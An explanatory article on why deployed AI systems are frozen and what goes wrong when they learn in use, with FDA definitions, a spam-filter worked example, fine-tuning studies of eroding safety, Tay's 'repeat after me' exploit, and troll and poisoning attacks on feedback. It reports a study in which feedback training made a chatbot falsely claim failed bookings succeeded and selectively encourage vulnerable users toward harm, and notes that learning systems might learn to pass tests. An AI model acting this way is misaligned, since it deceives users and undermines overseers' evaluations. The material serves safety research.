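# Locked and continuously adapting AI systems: why deployed systems are frozen, and how agents that learn in use might be governed

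## What do "locked" and "adaptive" mean?

A deployed AI system is locked if use does not change it, and adaptive if it keeps learning from the data it receives in use. A locked system gives the same result every time it receives the same input. An adaptive system may not, because its behaviour changes after release through a defined learning process. Many arrangements fall between the two. For example, developers commonly lock a version, collect data while it runs, and later replace it with a newer version that they have tested.

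The terms "locked" and "adaptive" come largely from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. If a device's software retrains itself on patient data, the hospital eventually has a different product from the one the FDA authorised. The same problem arises with spam filters, chatbots and autopilots, and the medical terms fit those cases about as well.

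### Models, weights, training and use

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, gives a more formal definition in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026): a mathematical construct that results from a training algorithm learning from data and that produces a prediction from new input data.

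*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a small example of a model that decides whether a film review is favourable. The model measures six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words, and whether the word "no" occurs. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. Positive words have a weight of 2.5 and negative words a weight of −5.0, so one negative word cancels two positive ones. For the sample review, the sum is 0.833. A function called the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Here the result is 0.70, the model's estimate of the probability that the review is favourable. The model classifies the review as favourable because this is above 0.5. A large language model has billions of weights rather than six, but Jurafsky and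 Martin point out that a neural network amounts to a series of such classifiers stacked on one another.

Training is the search for good weights. The maker assembles examples labeled with the right answers, runs the model on them, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The maker repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. Before release, the maker also runs the model on test data, which the FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource with no regulatory force, describes as examples never used in training.

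When a trained system is in use, it applies the formula to each new input to produce an answer, and the weights stay as training left them. The "learning" in "machine learning" refers to how training set those weights. A system learns from the conversations or scans it handles only if someone builds that in, though people new to the subject often assume it happens automatically.

### The FDA's definitions

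The usual definitions come from the FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It was a non-binding request for comment, but later writers on medical AI have kept its wording. The paper defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Its examples range from static look-up tables to complex classifiers, so a locked system can be simple or elaborate.

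A system can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. Many chatbots pick their words partly by chance, so a model whose weights have not changed can give two different answers to the same question. Under a strict reading, such a model is not locked. It seems better to count it as locked and to restate the definition in terms of probabilities, so that a system is locked if the same input always gives the same chance of each possible answer and use does not change those chances.

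A maker can still update a locked system. According to the 2019 paper, makers may update locked algorithms and validate the updates by manual processes. The FDA's glossary definition seems stricter, since it describes a locked model as one whose parameters or configuration cannot be updated. Taken literally, that would mean very little commercial software is locked. The sensible reading is that they cannot be updated through use. "Locked" then describes a particular version of a system, so version 3 stays the same until the maker replaces it with version 4.

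In the 2019 paper, an adaptive algorithm is one that changes its behaviour using a defined learning process, so the output for a given input may differ before and after a change. A program whose outputs vary because a sensor is failing is not adaptive, because the change doesn't come from a defined learning process. In its glossary, the FDA calls the same idea "continual machine learning", gives "adaptive model" as a synonym, and adds that the model retains its earlier knowledge while it takes in new data. In practice, a model may not fully retain that knowledge, because training on new examples can damage performance on old ones.

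In the same paper, the FDA divided adaptation into two stages, learning and updating, and this distinction is more useful than either definition. In the learning stage, the algorithm works out how to change its behaviour, for instance after the maker adds new cases to an existing training database. Updating happens when the new version goes into service, so the same scan can get different results before and after the update. To protect the next patient, any check of what the algorithm has learned has to take place between learning and updating, and some systems leave no time between the two.

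It is hard to establish how many medical products are locked and how many are adaptive. In 2019 the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had cleared or approved typically contained only locked algorithms, and in December 2024 the trade publication Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), a book chapter, points out that the FDA's published summaries did not show whether a cleared device was locked or adaptive. Its example is Illumeo, a system for managing medical images, which the manufacturer advertised as "adaptive" although the FDA's summary did not mention this. The manufacturer may well have used the word loosely. Still, the claim that practically all devices are locked rests on statements by people close to the market, and outsiders have little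 public information to check it against.

### Five questions behind one spectrum

The FDA's paper places medical software on a spectrum from locked to continuously learning. One spectrum isn't enough, because a system can be nearly locked in one respect and far from locked in another. Five questions separate these respects: what changes, what triggers the change, how often it happens, whether all copies change in the same way, and whether what the system learns must pass a test or human review before release.

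Usually the weights change, but the inputs can change too. In a hypothetical case from the 2019 paper, a program that detects an irregular heartbeat from heart-rate data starts to take blood-oxygen readings as well. In a language-model agent, the notes that it saves for later sessions can also change. Sometimes the part that changes belongs to someone other than the manufacturer, so the device behaves differently even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. IMDRF distinguishes a "model" from a "device", since a device may contain several models, and lists among the risks of AI devices a loss of performance when a third party alters a general-purpose model inside the device.

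The trigger may be the arrival of a single example, a date in the calendar, an engineer's decision, or a measured fall in accuracy. Accuracy often falls because of data drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how they relate to the right answer. Google's *Production ML systems*, a page from an introductory course, describes a model that predicts who will buy flowers. Trained once, on purchases from July and August, it works well for months until Valentine's Day, when its predictions become terrible. A shop could use the calendar as its trigger and retrain every January on a full year of sales, or it could use drift and retrain when accuracy drops, though the update would then always come after predictions had started to get worse.

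When people speak of a spectrum from locked to adaptive, they tend to mean how often a system changes. By 2024, the FDA was treating "locked" as a matter of degree in this sense. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer lists future changes in advance. The FDA asks how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, with answers ranging from yearly or less often, which makes a device "primarily 'locked'", to continuous adaptation to new data during use.

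The same guidance also distinguishes uniform changes, which reach every device on the market, from local ones, which depend on the characteristics of a particular clinic or patient. With local changes, two hospitals that bought the same product can get different answers about the same scan a year later. A change can be uniform even when the learning happens locally. In federated learning, a method that the FDA includes in its glossary, each hospital trains the model on its own patients and sends only the resulting model updates to a central server, which combines them into one improved model. If every hospital then installs the combined model, the change is uniform.

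The last distinction is what must happen between learning and release. The guidance separates modifications that software implements automatically from those that need human input, review or decision. It also calls the automatic kind "continuous learning", which can be confusing because a device that installs its own update once a year would qualify, but one that gets a new version every night after engineers approve it would not. Automatic updates can still be checked. Software can run a release gate, a test that a new version must pass before users receive it, and the FDA suggests that makers set boundaries on how far automatic updates may go.

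In periodic retraining, the maker trains a new version offline on collected data, tests it, and releases it to replace the old one. In online learning, the system changes its own weights as data arrive, after each example or small batch.

| | Never updated | Periodic retraining | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing | Weights, sometimes also inputs or design | Weights |
| Trigger | None | A date, a fall in accuracy, or a decision | Each new example or small batch |
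| How often | Never | Anywhere from nightly to every few years | Throughout use |
| Do copies change alike? | All stay the same | Usually yes | Only if they share one set of weights |
| Between learning and release | Nothing to release | A test, often a person as well | Often nothing, at most an automatic limit |

The word "online" also has a wider sense. Google uses it for any model whose makers train it "continuously or at least frequently", and says the drawback is that they must constantly build, test and release a new product. By the table above, a product that somebody tests before each release is periodically retrained, however short the period. The wider sense therefore covers two arrangements that differ on the last question in the table, the one that matters most for safety.

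### Four corrections to a spam filter

A model with one weight can show the difference. Suppose a spam filter's only input is the number of times the word "invoice" occurs in a message. It has a weight of 1 and no bias, and it sends a message to the spam folder if the output is above 0.5. If the word occurs once, the input is 1 and the output is σ(1) = 0.731, so the filter treats the message as spam.

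Now a user reports that the message was genuine. That report is a label of 0. For a model of this type, one step of gradient descent follows the rule

new weight = old weight − rate × (output − label) × input.

The rate controls how far each example moves the weight. With a rate of 0.5, the new weight is 1 − 0.5 × (0.731 − 0) × 1 = 0.634, and the output for the same message falls to 0.654. The filter still classifies it as spam. Three more users then report messages of the same kind.

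| Labels of 0 so far | Weight | Output for input 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.731 | Spam |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.654 | Spam |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.576 | Spam |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.505 | Spam |
| 4 | −0.233 | 0.442 | Not spam |

If the maker never updates the filter, the four reports have no effect and the output stays at 0.731. With online learning, the live filter's weight changes after every report, so a message that went to the spam folder in the morning reaches the inbox in the evening. With periodic retraining, the four reports go into a database. The maker can run the same arithmetic on a copy and get the same weight of −0.233, so the learning is identical. But the live filter is not updated, and its output stays at 0.731, until the maker releases the copy. If a test shows that the copy lets fraudulent invoices through, the maker can discard it before it reaches any user.

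Each report moved the output by less than 0.08. Somebody who reviewed the steps one at a time would have seen only small shifts in the direction users asked for, but together they flipped the decision. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* describes the same risk in medical software, where even anticipated changes may add up to a divergence that nobody expected.

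The same weight is used for every other message. It has changed from positive to negative, so the word "invoice" now counts as evidence that a message is genuine, and each repetition adds to that evidence. The output for a message containing the word twice has dropped from 0.881 to 0.386, which flips that decision too, although none of the four users reported a message of that kind.

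## Why does a safety test lose its value once a system learns?

A safety test covers one version of a system, which we can call M0. If the system is locked, the result describes what people are using until the maker replaces it. A system that learns in use becomes M1, then M2 and so on, and nobody has tested those versions. The result for M0 applies to them only if there is some reason to think that the changes since the test were small or harmless. In the spam filter example, a test of the original filter would have shown that it stops messages containing the word "invoice", but that was no longer true after four user reports.

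The main argument for freezing deployed systems is that a safety test loses its value once a system learns. Fazl Barez's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators check whether CodeBot will write malware, how much it can help exploit known vulnerabilities, and whether its code is secure by default. CodeBot passes, but after release its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

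Some of those users are security researchers, who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. CodeBot learns from them and becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities, which Barez calls capability drift. Other users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them truthfully explain that they test security for a living. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who object usually have legitimate requests, and it refuses less often. Barez calls this refusal erosion. It can happen without an attacker, though hostile users could speed it up. After six months, the reports on what CodeBot can do and what it refuses are both out of date.

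CodeBot is a forecast, because as of January 2026, when Barez was writing, the leading models did not yet learn in this way. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues add in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that the problem extends across users as well as time. If each user's copy learns separately, there are as many versions of M1 as users. Makers also calibrate their safety monitors on the released version, so the monitors may miss failures that appear later.

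A limit on how much each update can change the system would help, but only for a while. Suppose CodeBot complies with 2% of harmful requests at release, and no update can add more than 0.1 percentage points. After ten updates the rate is at most 3%, which may be acceptable, but after 500 it could be as high as 52%.

### Forgetting safety training

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve both. A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in those weights too, so new learning can overwrite it. Developers can currently make safety training one of the last changes to a model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it.

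Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion weights, on medicine, then law, then computer code, and later on finance and science. They used 5,000 harmless examples for each subject. After each subject, they scored the model's safety out of 100, combining refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias. The table shows the scores under ordinary fine-tuning and under SafeAnchor, their method for preserving safety.

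| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

Over the first three subjects, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average score on the specialised tasks from 38.2 to 62.7. A maker who watched only those tasks would have concluded that the updates were going well.

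For *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained three models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders, and measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 240 harmful prompts. On average, the rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. The increase was much smaller for Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

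It also varied with the order. Science questions raised Llama's rate to 10.4% when they came first, but the runs in which they came last ended at 47.7% on average. In one Mistral run the rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% at the last step, though it still ended above where it had started. Barez writes that the evaluation of a learning system has a "half-life", which suggests steady decay. If that were right, evaluators could work out when to test again. These results are much less regular, so a timetable based on past decay could easily miss a bad update. (Guo and colleagues found that order made little difference, but with other tasks and a broader safety score.)

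Some of the caution these models lost was excessive. Llama-3-8B originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and about 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Many users would call that an improvement. It therefore seems plausible to me that CodeBot's refusals would erode too, since feedback from satisfied users would push it in the same direction.

Screening the training data would not reliably prevent the damage. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model's compliance with harmful requests sometimes reaches its maximum after training on as few as 100 harmless examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters can catch openly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless-looking ones that erode safety. The loss may be partly reversible. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes "spurious forgetting",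 in which a model keeps the knowledge a task needs but stops applying it properly. This makes repair easier, but it doesn't protect people who use the model before it is repaired.

This evidence is by analogy, because the experiments used small open models and batches of thousands of examples that researchers had chosen. Learning from live users might weaken safety less, because each step is smaller, or more, because nobody chooses the examples.

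### Learning from data the system has changed

A system can forget even when the new data are accurate. A separate problem is that when people act on its predictions, they change the data it later learns from.

Suppose that 100 intensive-care patients share a pattern of readings, and that 40 of them would die without extra care. A model flags all 100, doctors give them extra care, and only 20 die. The hospital's records now link the pattern to a 20% risk of death. A new model trained on those records estimates the risk at 20%, when the risk without extra care is 40%. If the alarm goes off only above 30%, the next 100 patients with the pattern don't trigger it, so they get no extra care and 40 of them die.

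*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model becoming the victim of its own success. It also describes the reverse, using a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%.

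Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the first kind of loop using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They divided the data into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period, and applied it to patients in the next. In a chosen share of the cases where the model had correctly predicted death, they changed the outcome to survival, as if doctors had heeded the warning and saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

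The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths, so most of the damage showed up as false alarms. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, specificity (the share of survivors for whom the model rightly raises no alarm) fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. False alarms therefore rose from 56% of survivors to 73%. Performance levelled off after one or two rounds of retraining. The final paper appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives its result as a 9% to 39% loss of specificity. These losses are relative, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27, which is 17 percentage points, counts as 39%.

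Using one model also made others perform worse. When a hospital had already used a model that predicts kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury had also prevented some of the deaths the new model was supposed to learn from. When two models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

I would treat the exact figures with caution, because they come from a simulation. It also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into bad outcomes, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a reassuring score. At the 5% setting, that assumption may account for much of the drop. Still, the mechanism is hard to dispute. Vaid and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, telling the model which patients had received an intervention and leaving those patients out of the retraining data, but each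 only partly restored specificity.

Periodic retraining, as in the simulated hospital, leaves time for a test before release. But if the test uses the hospital's own recent records, it has the same flaw as the training data. As Balcarcel and colleagues note, the model whose warnings save the most patients can look the least accurate. A locked model can look bad for the same reason, but it keeps giving the warnings. To tell whether a model is inaccurate or only looks that way, the hospital has to know which patients were treated differently because of a prediction. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking this.

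### Better on average, worse for the people using it

An update can score higher than the old version on its test and still lead to worse decisions. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that the system is dependable for elderly patients and stops checking its predictions for them. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

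Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Always accepting the advice therefore earned nothing on average, and workers made money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers' scores improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, their scores fell below those of workers whose Marvin had not been updated.

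With these payments, a worker who knows that Marvin fails only on blue squares, which make up 20% of the objects, accepts its advice on the other 80% and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If an update makes Marvin right on every blue square but wrong on 15% of all objects, none of them blue squares, a worker who keeps to the old rule accepts correct advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%. The worker's average then falls to 0.2 cents per object, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

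In the experiment, workers relearned how Marvin behaved and their scores settled again, so a single update is a temporary setback. If a system changes every day, its users may never finish relearning, though Bansal and colleagues did not test that.

They proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In one simulated update to a model that predicts deaths in hospital, the score was only 40%, although the new model was better overall. This was a harsh comparison, because the old model had learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. Even with a high score, the new errors could all fall on one group of patients. In the example of the doctor, the old version gets 95 of every 100 cases right, and the new version must also get at least 93 of those right. That is a score of about 98%, but the other two cases could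 both be elderly patients.

A maker can penalize new errors during retraining. Bansal and colleagues found that this achieved some compatibility with the old version with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot. The maker must also compare the two versions case by case, which requires a fixed old version.

### Incidents that nobody can replay

When a locked system gives a harmful answer, its maker can load the same version and enter the same input to reproduce the answer. If the system is a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance, the maker can repeat the input many times and measure how often the harmful answer comes up. Engineers can then test a fix on that exact failure, and the maker can warn everyone who uses that version.

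With a learning system, the version that gave the answer may have existed for only a few minutes. The maker can recover it only by having saved its weights, or by having saved M0 and every later example in order and running the learning again. The second method requires keeping just four reports for the spam filter, but for a chatbot it requires keeping a very large number of private conversations, some of which users may want deleted.

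Without such records, it is hard to establish what caused the harm. Barez points out that it could be the original training, the learning after release, or both. This matters for liability because the company that trained the model may not be the one that let it learn from customers. Version names also stop identifying a particular model. "GPT-4-0613" refers to one fixed model, but a model that changes with every conversation has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. I know of no documented accident that investigators failed to trace for this reason, so the concern is based on how such systems work.

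### Does freezing solve the problem, or would more testing?

A test result depends on the conditions in which a model is used as well as on the model itself, and freezing keeps only the model constant. ACP Internist reports that patient data changed so much during the first wave of COVID-19 that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts. Test results for a locked system can therefore become outdated too. But the system's maker at least knows that the model has not changed, and can run the same version on new data to find out what has gone wrong.

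The other objection is that makers could test a learning system repeatedly. SafeAnchor includes a check of this kind. After each subject, it runs the model on 200 harmful prompts, and if the refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below its original level, it triggers a short round of repair training. The check took only about five minutes, and a repair took about five more. The final safety scores in the table above are good, but most of the benefit came from restrictions on how training could change the weights. When Guo and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time, the check and repair raised the score only from 83.7 to 85.2.

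Repairs can also do harm that a narrow test will miss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each round of training. With their combined method, Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 52.1% to 7.4%, but its rate of refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 13.0% to 61.5%. A variant that trained the model to imitate M0's output probabilities on those examples kept both rates much closer to their original values, at 46.7% and 18.1%. This kept the change small, in line with the argument about M0, but it also left most of Mistral's original harmful behaviour in place.

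Small changes also take many prompts to detect. If a model complies with about 6% of harmful prompts, a test of 240 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish a one-point rise from chance. To detect that rise with reasonable confidence, the maker would need a fresh sample of about 9,500 prompts for every version. That sample would cover only one of a general-purpose assistant's many kinds of behaviour.

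The people who run the tests are a further limit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside testers who already face short testing windows and limited access, and who depend on companies' goodwill. Barez also worries that a system which learns from everything it meets will learn to pass its tests instead of becoming safe. That problem seems easier to handle. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest pausing the learning during tests, and a maker could also test a copy and then discard it.

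How much assurance repeated testing can restore therefore depends on what the system does. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a system with well-defined tasks can go through a full set of tests after every learning step. They consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user, because there would be too many tasks and versions to test.

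## What happened when chatbots learned from their users?

In the experiments on forgetting, researchers chose the training examples, but when a chatbot learns from the public, its users choose them, and some users are careless or hostile. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Tay is weaker evidence against letting deployed systems learn than the people who often cite it suppose, because users dictated much of what it posted. Later research, some of it on hundreds of thousands of real conversations, shows more clearly how users can make a model worse.

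### Tay

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search unit designed Tay to write like a 19-year-old American woman. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, they built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. People could chat with Tay on Twitter or send it pictures to caption. It had some filters and gave canned answers on a few sensitive subjects. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and that this would make the experience more personal.

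Users soon found that Tay would copy whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, but Tay replied only that it didn't comment on such things. The user then dictated the remark, and Tay posted it. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, whose users joined in. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft took it offline. A week later Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test, and it got stuck in a loop, posting the same complaint several times a second.

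Microsoft's explanation changed over three days. The company first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Finally, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the vulnerability that a coordinated attack exploited. Only the first statement points to learning. The other two would fit a badly designed command just as well, and Lee did not specify the vulnerability.

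### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

*Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that nearly all of Tay's offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function that copied users' sentences on command. Such copying is not learning, and a completely locked chatbot with the same function would have posted the same sentences. The post's author claims to have looked at tens of thousands of the tweets, and quotes The Verge, which searched them and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. The post also argues that Tay ran on hand-written rules from an open-source chatbot library, but this is an outsider's inference from Tay's behaviour, and Microsoft has not confirmed it.

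Some of Tay's tweets don't fit the dictation theory, because nobody had dictated them in the same exchange. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". These answers don't show that Tay learned from its users, though, since the phrases could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build it.

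MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes a stronger claim in an entry reproduced by PromptRiskDB: attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's data, and Tay then produced the same kind of language unprompted in conversations with innocent users. If this is true, Tay did learn from the attack. Outsiders can't check the claim because Microsoft never disclosed what happened to a message after Tay received it. The message might have changed the model's weights, entered a database of possible replies, affected only later replies to the same user, or had no lasting effect. Microsoft also never published how many offensive tweets followed a command.

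Tay therefore shows that hostile users can find a weakness in a public chatbot within hours, and that a company may miss it despite testing. It provides much less evidence about online learning, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how much took place.

### XiaoIce and Lee Luda

In the apology, Lee compared Tay with XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. About 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and its success had led the company to wonder how such a chatbot would do in a very different culture. Readers could easily conclude that the two chatbots were much alike and that American users had behaved worse.

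XiaoIce also reused what people said to it, but Microsoft screened that material. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes a database of messages paired with replies, from which the system picks an answer. By May 2018, XiaoIce had collected more than 30 billion pairs from its own conversations, and it drew 70% of its responses from them. It could therefore change with use even if no model's weights changed. Before a pair entered the database, software checked whether the reply suited XiaoIce's persona, and removed personal information and inappropriate content.

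If Tay worked similarly but without adequate screening, it could have repeated one user's dictated remarks to other users. This is speculation, and the paper describes XiaoIce as it was two years after Tay. The two chatbots also differed in language, platform and audience, so comparing them cannot show how much the screening mattered.

Freezing a chatbot does not remove what it learned before release. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released its chatbot Lee Luda in December 2020 and withdrew it in January 2021 after it made offensive remarks about minorities. Neither these remarks nor the company's breach of privacy required live learning. The trouble came mainly from the training data, which consisted of private messages that people had submitted to another of the company's apps. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company for how it had used the messages.

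### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta made a more careful attempt to learn from the public with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, call their plan continual learning, but they say in a footnote that "the model is not updated online". Meta planned to retrain it periodically on users' conversations. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could explain a thumbs down by choosing a reason such as "off topic" or "rude". A safety classifier checked both users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and if one looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

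The team expected some users to teach the chatbot badly on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) divided users into "helpers" and "trolls" and tested ways to learn from the helpers while ignoring the trolls. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels that users supplied, which is a simpler task than conversation. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

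Their filters check for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. The researchers train a model on part of the data and compare its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. They can then remove each label that disagrees with the prediction, everything from a user whose labels disagree too often, or both. The table gives the final classifier's error rate. The last column is for "gaslight" trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe.

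| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter undid most of the damage, even though only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it should have caught. Against gaslight trolls, all three filters made the classifier worse than it was with no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labeled messages of the same difficult kind. A filter that looks for disagreement has little to compare the trolls' examples with if only trolls supply examples of that type.

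Real users differed from the simulated trolls. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and just over a quarter met that definition. Paid reviewers rated 75% of the human messages good in ordinary conversations and 45% in adversarial ones. The chatbot's messages were rated good more often in both groups, at 86% and 77%.

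This made imitating the users a bad idea. When the researchers trained a small version of BlenderBot on everything people had written to it, its score for good replies fell from 83% to 79%. They got better results with a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would approve of a reply. They used it to label the chatbot's own past replies as good or bad, then trained the chatbot to produce more good replies and fewer bad ones, which raised the score to 90%. The reward model also produced this score, so human ratings of the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, are a better test. Judges rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

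Troll filtering contributed little. A reward model trained on users' thumbs was 80.7% accurate, and removing suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%. It seems that many people who wrote abuse to the chatbot still rated its replies honestly, so there were fewer false labels to remove than in the simulation. The larger problem was noise. When users marked a reply as inappropriate, the paid reviewers nevertheless judged it to be good 46% of the time. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid reviewers reached 88.8%, although there were four times as many labels from users. (Paid reviewers also labeled the test examples, which probably favoured it somewhat.)

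The training that raised the small model's score to 90% also reduced its safety in the most hostile conversations, from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues used separate training to teach the model to suggest another subject only in unsafe conversations. This raised its safety in the most hostile ones to 99.6% without lowering its general score.

The BlenderBot results also don't rule out a deliberate attack on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with small models that feedback from a single ordinary user could make a retrained model give false information to everyone.

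### When honest approval is the problem

Trolls give ratings they know to be wrong, but a model can also go wrong by learning from people who sincerely like what it says. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users, but research had already shown that the problem can go well beyond flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. In each round, another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highly rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

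In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

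Most real people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the second experiment with a mixed population in which only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see a short description of each user's character, and it learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and appropriate advice to the others. One would expect this from training that maximises approval, because treating the two groups differently earns good ratings from both. Someone who sampled conversations at random would find nothing wrong in about 98% of them. The effect persisted when the explicit statement that certain users were gullible was removed.

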